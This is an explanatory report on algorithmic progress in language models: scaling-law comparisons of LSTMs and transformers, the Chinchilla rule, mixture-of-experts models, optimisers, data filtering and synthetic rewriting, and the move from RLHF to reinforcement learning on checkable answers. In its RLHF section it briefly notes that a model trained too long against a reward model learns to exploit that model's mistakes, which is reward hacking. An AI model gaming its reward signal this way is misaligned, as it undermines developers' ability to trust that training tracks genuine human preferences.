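The 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its reducible loss falls faster as compute grows. The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's, so most of the increase in the exponent came with the original 2017 design.

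The compute-equivalent gain follows from setting the two losses equal. If the LSTM has a budget of C, a transformer matches it with 4,175·C^0.7204 FLOP, and the gain is

f(C) = C / (4,175·C^0.7204) = C^0.2796 / 4,175

| LSTM's training compute | LSTM's loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.88 | 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP | 1,200 times |

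The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Because the slopes differ, the measured gain also depends on which design gets the stated budget. An LSTM would need about 9 × 10^19 FLOP to match the loss of a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP, a gain of 91, compared with 26 when the LSTM gets the 10^18 FLOP. When the transformer gets 10^24 FLOP, the gain is about 19,000.

The figures for 10^24 FLOP are a very long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and nobody has trained an LSTM at close to modern scale. The comparison also depends on how well each design was tuned. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow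 the gap.

### Balancing parameters and text

The Chinchilla rule changed only how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Under the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues, parameters grew as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. For a budget of 10^23 FLOP, that rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same budget.

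This mistake does more harm as compute grows, because a larger share of the compute goes into parameters with too little text to train them. In the loss formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, the penalty for limited text is B/D^b. Gundlach and colleagues use the original Chinchilla constants, which include b = 0.28. If D grows as C^0.27, this penalty shrinks only as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076). With the best split of compute between parameters and text, both A/N^a and B/D^b shrink as C^(−0.154), about twice as fast.

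Gundlach and colleagues calculated the loss under the Kaplan split, then how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 3.4 times at 10^22 and about 7 times at 10^23. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at 10^23 is about 4 times, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

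This helps explain why the mistake lasted until 2022. A laboratory that compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have seen hardly any difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that finding the error took many expensive training runs, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

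### How the gains add up

The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Together they make up about 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts models, contributes a factor of about 2.6.

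The older estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements could explain the difference, as could an error in either number. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

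Suppose a developer had adopted a good transformer recipe in 2018 and never changed it, only training larger models each year. The developer would have made no algorithmic progress relative to that recipe, but the recipe's efficiency relative to an LSTM would have risen every year because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this apparent progress at about 63% a year for a fixed modern recipe. A historical rate of 3 times a year therefore doesn't show that algorithms would have improved that fast had compute stayed constant.

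*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the gain in that case. It starts from an earlier result by Gundlach and colleagues, a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 along the path that compute actually took, or a doubling roughly every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the same years falls to 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months.

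The revised curves give a similar result. At 10^18 FLOP, the transformer's gain is a factor of 26 or 91, depending on which design has that budget. Doubling this to allow for mixture-of-experts models gives a total of 52 or 182, which means a doubling time of 17 or 13 months. These doubling times are still averages over very uneven progress. Almost all of the gain at this scale came from the transformer, and progress was much slower after it.

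Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on the size of training runs. Forethought argues that if most gains depended on rising compute, a cap would remain effective for longer than the historical rate suggests. But relying on this would be unwise, because the calculation covers only pretraining loss and leaves out better data and training after pretraining.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gave a good reason to doubt that scale dependence explains nearly all of the measured progress. The dataset behind the 22,000-fold estimate contains many transformers released at different dates after 2018 and trained with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistical fit should have found little progress in those years. But the commenter acknowledged that the fit separates the effects of date and compute poorly.

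The other reason is that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's review. Ho, whose own estimate is being challenged, accepts that scale dependence played an important part. But a steeper scaling curve gives little benefit to a developer whose compute barely grows, so he thinks better data is the likelier explanation for that year's gains.

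### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through all of the network's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large blocks in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Because training compute depends on the number of parameters each token uses, a developer can add experts so that the model can store more patterns, with little change in the compute per token.

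The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. Training takes about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP per token, by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter. A dense model of the same size would take 9.6 × 10^10.

The 16-billion-parameter mixture performs worse than a dense model of the same size, so the saving of almost 6 times is not its compute-equivalent gain. Measuring that gain requires a comparison with a dense model that reaches the same loss. Drawing on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at 2 times or less with the number of experts held constant, and they treat it as independent of scale.

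More recent work points to larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law in which the gain depends mainly on the share of parameters that is active and grows with the compute budget. It predicts a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP when 3.1% of parameters are active. Forethought cites another study that estimates a gain of 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, also growing with scale. The two estimates don't agree well, since the larger gain is at the smaller budget.

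*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to reach a different conclusion. In its analysis, loss falls as active parameters increase, with the same exponent as in a dense network, and extra experts mainly change the constants. The gain would then stay about the same at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

Both views could be right if developers change the design as they scale up. With a fixed number of experts, the gain may be roughly constant. But larger budgets make it practical to train many more experts and activate a smaller share of them, which raises the gain. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each mixture layer and routes each token to 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share. Kimi K2, a later model, has 384 experts per layer.

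If the true gain were 7 times instead of 2, the 3,360-fold total would rise to about 11,800, close to the old estimate. If the gain also grew with scale, scale-dependent changes would make up about 97% of the total in logarithmic terms. That would strengthen the main argument of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* but contradict one of the paper's assumptions.

Results from complete models are harder to interpret. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* gives an average score of 76.7 for Instella-MoE on pretraining benchmarks, higher than the score for OLMo-3-7B, a dense model with about 7 billion parameters. Instella-MoE uses about 40% as much compute per token. But the two models also differ in training text and attention design, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the experts.

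### Newer optimisers

An optimiser updates a model's parameters using the gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move to lower the loss. AdamW, the standard choice for years, scales each parameter's step separately, based on the recent size of its gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, computes the update for each weight matrix as a whole.

The averaged gradient of a matrix can be written as UΣV^T, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces this with approximately UV^T, which gives every direction the same strength. The matrix therefore changes more along directions that a few stronger ones would otherwise dominate. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that Muon implementations still use AdamW for some parameters, including the embedding and output layers.

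Papers often claim that a new optimiser speeds up training by 1.4 to 2 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, using models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They tuned each of eleven optimisers separately and measured how many tokens AdamW needed to match each one's final loss.

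The best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, models trained with Muon had a lower loss than those trained with AdamW but not a better average benchmark score (66.98% against 67.15%). A scaling law fitted to 16 of the runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

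Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger speedups claimed for new optimisers to poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Comparisons made partway through training can also mislead, because optimisers may change rank as the learning rate falls towards the end.

Poor tuning may explain why the gain shrinks as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how to adjust the learning rate and other settings as a network grows. Muon and two related optimisers kept a gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but quickly lost it with the wrong ones. They also point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference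 in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute. A small tuning error can therefore create or erase the whole gain.

Members of the team that found the decline later proposed a remedy in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). They fixed the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update, so that the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns at each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens to match this version of Muon, but only about 1.1 times as many to match ordinary Muon. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 lower than its AdamW counterpart, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

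An optimiser that needs fewer tokens can still take longer to train a model. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two image models with each optimiser from the same starting parameters. Muon won every primary comparison on equal data. When compared by training time, it still led for the image models, but AdamW led for the language models because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Better code can reduce this overhead to less than 10%, according to work cited by Wen and colleagues. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, so the method works at scale, but its gain over a well-tuned AdamW at that size remains unknown.

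### Work that makes larger runs possible

Much of the engineering behind recent models saves few or no FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues point out that several components with small measured gains, such as newer normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules, make training more stable. A run that fails halfway wastes all its compute, but comparisons of successful runs leave out that waste. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, reduces the time chips spend moving data without changing the number of operations. Other methods split a network across thousands of chips.

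Attention has changed mainly to save memory. A transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. In 2019, researchers introduced a version in which all the parallel parts of an attention layer share one set of keys and values. This made long texts practical but lowered quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. One of them, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses it, and Instella-MoE uses a modified form. The post describes such changes as very important but doesn't quantify their effect.

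As clusters grow, engineers also have to work hard to keep utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, from falling. A commenter on the post collected figures of 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024. In a FLOP count, this work shows up as growth in compute, but the gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule also depended on it, because scale-dependent improvements need large runs to deliver their benefits.

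### What remains after the transformer

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably produced less than a 10-fold gain in total, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes a gain of about 3-fold from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2-fold from everything they left out.

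The last factor is a guess, and critics think it is too low. One commenter counted more than 40 innovations in recent open models, while Gundlach and colleagues had tested six. The 40 include Muon, latent attention, better ways to spread tokens evenly among experts, and training a model to predict several tokens at once. Gundlach replied that these lay outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper's 3,360-fold total doesn't measure how fast algorithms have improved since then. Counting innovations doesn't measure it either, because the gains overlapped so much in the ablation experiments.

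The post estimates that better data contributed most to the savings in nanochat, the small project that matches GPT-2. It splits the 100-fold saving that cheaper hardware doesn't explain into factors of 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better training text. These are rough guesses chosen to multiply to 100, and no one has tested them by retraining nanochat on GPT-2's original data.

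## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Better training text has probably saved more compute since 2019 than better model designs have, at least for small models scored on easy tests. The main evidence is an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published in September 2026. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models between 2019 and 2025.

### Old recipes on new text, new recipes on old text

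Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public text corpus for each year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include the changes to architecture and optimisers made in between. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

They trained combinations of the two from scratch at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokeniser throughout. For each combination they tried several network sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the training corpus. They compared the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because loss on any fixed text would have favoured models trained on the corpus most like it.

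At 10^19 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain since 2019 was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models, or 1.51 and 1.24 times a year.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Predicting each score as the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the corpus accounts for 88% of the variance, so newer text helped old and new recipes by broadly similar amounts. The other 12% includes noise, since they trained each of these combinations only once.

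The two gains still don't multiply. Their product is 44, but changing the recipe and corpus together gave only about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57 times a year. One possible reason is that the new recipe helps less at smaller compute budgets, and the new text has already cut the compute needed from 10^19 FLOP to below 10^18. Noise in the scores could also explain some of the gap.

A gain of 1.57 times a year is well below the usual estimate of 3 times. Patel and Han point out that their runs were too small to show many scale-dependent gains, and that they left out better tokenisers, new sources of text and synthetic text. The result also depends on which corpora are chosen to represent each year. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions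 in ordinary English.

### From web pages to training text

Most of these corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into a corpus called FineWeb. They tested each step by training small models that differed only in their data.

The first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these contain many menus and much boilerplate, and training on text extracted again from the raw pages gave a clearly better model. The team then removed adult sites, pages not in English and pages full of repetition.

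Next comes deduplication, which removes near-copies. For each page, the team computed 112 hashes from its five-word sequences. Two pages agree on any one hash with a probability equal to their similarity s, the share of sequences they have in common. The hashes form 14 groups of 8, and two pages count as duplicates if they agree on every hash in at least one group:

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages with a similarity of 0.75 have a 77% chance of counting as duplicates, compared with 5% at a similarity of 0.5.

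Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better than removing them across all the snapshots at once, which cut up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. In the one old snapshot that was examined, the text that survived was worse than the text that was removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction, language and basic quality filters | 36 trillion |
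| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Simple rules, such as a minimum share of lines that end in punctuation | 15 trillion |
| Classifier for educational pages | 1.3 trillion |

The classifier in the last row makes by far the deepest cut, and produces a separate corpus called FineWeb-Edu. It works as follows:

1. A large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grades 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its instructions stress school-level knowledge, so that it doesn't simply favour technical abstracts.
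2. A much smaller model learns to predict these grades from a numerical summary of each page. It trains on 410,000 of them, and the team uses the other 50,000 to check it.
3. The small model grades all 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6,000 hours of H100 chip time.
4. The team keeps the pages that score at least 3.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb, and 37% after training on the same number of tokens of FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a test of school science, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model needed 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took 300 billion with the next-best public corpus.

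Developers also choose how much code, mathematics and other material to mix with the web text, either by judgement or by training small models on different mixes. They have no single standard of quality to guide them. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the FineWeb-Edu classifier with another popular one and finds that only 368 web domains appear in both classifiers' top 1,000.

### Data that resembles the tests

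A year before Patel and Han, Beren Millidge proposed a similar experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and bet that most of the gain would come from the data. Millidge argues that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because its developers used more text, and text much closer to the tasks models are tested on. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam. The post relies on experience in the field and offers little data.

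*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a filter that selects text resembling benchmark questions. It ranks a sample of web pages by their similarity to examples from the benchmarks' training sets, trains a classifier to extend the ranking to the whole pool, and by default keeps the top 10%. Averaged over ten benchmarks, BETR cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 4.7 compared with no filtering. The reduction was 10.4-fold on an easy science test but only 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

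The same models averaged 44.2 on 39 benchmarks that the filter had not targeted, while models trained with an ordinary quality filter averaged 46.3. Some of the apparent gain in general efficiency therefore comes from training text that better matches the targeted benchmarks.

This matters for the 12-fold result because Penedo and colleagues used nine of the ten OLMES benchmarks to choose FineWeb's filters, and Ultra-FineWeb is a further selection from FineWeb. The gain could be much smaller on other tasks. Choosing data by benchmark scores may also explain why data looks less important when researchers measure loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting for 2012 to 2023, the gap left for data and everything else they hadn't measured was only 3.2-fold in an earlier version of the paper and 6.5-fold in the latest.

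But Millidge's claim includes synthetic mathematics and code, worked examples that companies pay experts to write, and practice environments for reinforcement learning, as well as web filtering. Patel and Han tested only the filtering, so data could have contributed more to recent frontier models than their experiment suggests.

### Do large models need filtered text?

Patel and Han warn that their gains from better data might be smaller for larger models. Low-quality data takes up capacity that a small model needs to learn from the rest, while a large model has enough capacity for both.

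The BETR experiments are somewhat reassuring because they cover more than 500 models and budgets up to about 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times Patel and Han's largest, and filtering still helped at that scale. But the best filter became less strict as budgets grew. Keeping 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and the fitted trend puts the best share at about 30% at 10^23. If extended further, the trend reaches 100%, meaning no filtering, at around 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That budget is well beyond the data, and the formula may fail as the share approaches 100%.

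Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, estimate that filtering stops helping much later. They trained models on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples, repeating the data as many times as helped. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text. A model of that size even benefited from extra pages with their words shuffled, presumably because it could still learn which words occur together.

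Larger samples needed larger models and more passes before the unfiltered text gave better results. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and predict a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of current frontier pretraining. The BETR trend probably gives a lower figure in part because its pool had already been cleaned, so its unfiltered data contains much less junk. Both results suggest that laboratories should relax their filters as they scale up, and that a strict filter helps less at the frontier than at 10^19 FLOP.

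Strict filters also leave too little text for a large run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens. Ultra-FineWeb has about 1 trillion tokens in English, so the model would have to train on each page about 40 times. The benefit of repetition diminishes after about four passes.

Patel and Han's experiment was too small for repetition to matter. A run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens at the same ratio, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of newer corpora being bigger. At 10^22 FLOP, a model would have to pass over OpenWebText about 20 times, which would increase the measured gain from newer data. The value of filtering may therefore fall with scale while the value of quantity rises, and nobody has repeated the experiment at a scale that would show which effect is larger.

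### Repeating the search on a fixed stock

Curation suits a laboratory that wants steady gains, because the work consists largely of trying a filter, training a model and checking the scores. Testing a filter by training a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch takes about 1,200 hours of H100 time. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) cut this to about 110 hours by mixing the candidate text into the last 10 billion training tokens of a nearly finished model and measuring how much its scores improve. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that automated researchers could run many such tests.

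But tests that use little compute can mislead. Wang and colleagues note that after 8 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu beat one trained on FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, but after 380 billion tokens the FineWeb model was ahead. They also tried to train a better classifier on the data their first one had selected. The first round helped, but later rounds brought no further gain and sometimes made the resulting models worse.

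Better filtering also doesn't add any text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Moving from OpenWebText to a well-filtered crawl of the whole web was a large step, and developers can't repeat it.

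### Can synthetic text extend the stock?

Synthetic pretraining text is often made by prompting a language model to rewrite a real page, for example as clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes these two styles. Rewriting is now common on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests different prompts, rewriting models and source texts, and uses the best combination to produce a corpus of 486 billion tokens.

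If the model that rewrites the training text is stronger than the model being trained, rewriting is partly distillation, and the compute saving again depends on someone having already trained the stronger model. Filters like FineWeb-Edu's also rely on a stronger model, but only to choose which pages to keep.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include the compute needed to generate the rewrites:

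C = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

The first term is the usual compute for training the new model. In the second, N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter uses about two FLOP per parameter to read each token and two more to write one. As the new model grows, a fixed rewriter uses a smaller part of the total compute, which is one reason the best share of rewrites rises with compute. On general web text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22.

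At 10^22 FLOP, the team trained a 22-billion-parameter model on this mix, using rewrites from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. By the formula, generating the rewrites took under 2% of the compute. The new model's loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on real text alone. It beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 types of text with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, so a model trained on rewrites can outperform the model that wrote them. For mathematics and code, rewrites alone worked best. Those gains look more like distillation, because SmolLM2's developers had trained it on better mathematics and code than the web corpus contained.

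Roberts and colleagues tested rewriting with little outside help. They made each rewriter the same size as the new model and trained it on the same 5 billion tokens, then taught it to follow instructions using only 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model. Repeating the real text stopped helping after about three passes, while mixing it with rewrites gave a lower loss at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Their compute budgets exclude pretraining the rewriter, which would add a third to the smallest budget but only about 4% to the largest.

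*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) went further and used reinforcement learning to train the rewriter to stay faithful to the source and target what the new model had not yet learned. With a tenth of the text needed to meet Chinchilla's ratio, models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters performed as if they had 3.4 to 5.2 times as many distinct tokens as repetition provides. But the rewriter started from a model already trained on far more text, so some outside knowledge may have leaked into the rewritten text despite the faithfulness checks.

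If a fivefold extension of the text supply also worked for frontier models, it would support about 25 times more compute, because the best amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute. That is two years of scaling at the recent growth rate of 5 times a year. But the evidence for such an extension comes from corpora of a few billion tokens, and Roberts and colleagues found smaller gains when they started from a better-filtered corpus, as a leading laboratory would.

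Rewriting also can't supply facts or skills that neither the source nor the rewriter contains. Developers need new material from experts, users or practice environments for those. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that needing such data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

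## How did the field move from GPT pretraining to models that reason before they answer?

Between 2018 and 2025, developers moved from models that were only pretrained to models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They first made pretraining runs larger, then trained models on human feedback, prompted them to reason step by step, and finally used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The last change greatly improved models' abilities with almost no change in pretraining loss, so the pretraining estimates in the earlier sections largely leave out this gain.

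### Scaling up pretraining

Before 2018, developers usually trained a separate network for each language task on human-labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-1, released that year with 117 million parameters, was pretrained on books and then needed only brief further training for each task. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could attempt a task from a prompt alone, though often badly. GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could perform a task given a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Developers could therefore use one expensive training run for many tasks instead of training a network for each.

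GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 have similar designs, and most of the improvement came from scale. On MMLU, a knowledge test where random guessing gives 25%, they scored 32.4%, 43.9% and 86.4% respectively, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team on why they took this approach. They could predict how far the loss would fall as they scaled up, and they had found that a lower loss brought greater intelligence in ways they couldn't fully explain. By their convention, each whole version number stood for a 100-fold increase, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about tenfold, and a laboratory can afford very few more steps of that size.

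### Learning from human judgements

A pretrained model continues text, so GPT-3 might respond to a request for a recipe with a list of similar requests. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people also compare pairs of responses, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

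OpenAI used both methods to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022. Human raters preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. A little extra training therefore saved a lot of inference compute on everyday requests.

RLHF needed a capable model to start from. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow quotes Dario Amodei as saying that models were scaled up because earlier ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". RLHF also can't be improved simply by adding more compute. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that trains against it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes, so developers have to stop training early.

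### Reasoning in writing

A transformer performs roughly the same number of operations for each token, however hard the question. If it answers immediately, it has to do all the work in one pass through the network. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gives it many more passes and lets it use its earlier results.

In 2022, Google researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt and raised PaLM's score on a set of school word problems from 18% to 57%. The score rose to 74% when they had the model write many chains of thought for each problem and took the most common final answer. Both methods used more compute at inference but required no further training. Small models wrote fluent but wrong reasoning and gained little.

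Prompting could only bring out reasoning that the model had learned from its training text. Most published text leaves out false starts and corrections, and pretraining teaches the model to predict a likely next token, whether or not that token leads to the right answer.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 74%. OpenAI has not published the full method. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project guesses that the method combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data.

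The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its training in detail. The core of the method is a loop:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single final number or code that has to pass tests.
2. The model writes a group of different chains of thought for each problem, say 16, each ending in an answer. Random sampling makes them differ.
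3. The program marks each answer, for example with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training code compares each chain's reward with the group's average. It makes every token in the better chains slightly more probable and every token in the worse ones slightly less.
5. The updated model attempts new problems, and the loop repeats thousands of times.

The comparison in step 4 is the chain's advantage:

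advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 chains reach the right answer. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right chain has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If checking its work or abandoning a bad approach leads to more right answers, training makes those behaviors more common, so nobody has to tell the model how to reason.

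This also explains why a strong pretrained model is useful here. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9^16). If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted.

DeepSeek first tried the loop on its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME during training, and its chains of thought grew much longer. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and added more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

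The reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero took little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the chip-hours used for pretraining.

Copying R1's reasoning ability into another model took even less compute, an extreme example of catch-up progress through distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written with R1's help, and the model scored 72.6% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

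The gains from a better reinforcement learning algorithm can depend on scale, as they do in pretraining. In *To Critic or Not to Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared two common algorithms in more than 1,200 training runs. The older one, PPO, trains an extra network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, has no critic and instead compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts. With little compute, the critic could reduce the number of attempts needed by enough to make up for the compute used to train it. At larger scales, GRPO could match PPO's performance with less compute.

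### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

When it announced o1, OpenAI published two charts of AIME scores, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but each covers roughly a 100-fold range. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With more reinforcement learning compute, it rose about half as fast, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

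If both lines hold at once, the score is approximately

score = constant + 15·log10(T) + 30·log10(I)

where T is the compute for reinforcement learning and I is the inference compute per answer. The score stays the same as long as T × I² does. To answer equally well with a tenth of the thinking, the model would therefore need 100 times more reinforcement learning.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model will answer, because a developer pays for training once but for inference on every question. The example below assumes a model with 50 billion active parameters, which uses about 10^11 FLOP per token and will answer a billion questions. The three options would give the same score. The starting amounts are invented, but the exchange rate comes from the charts.

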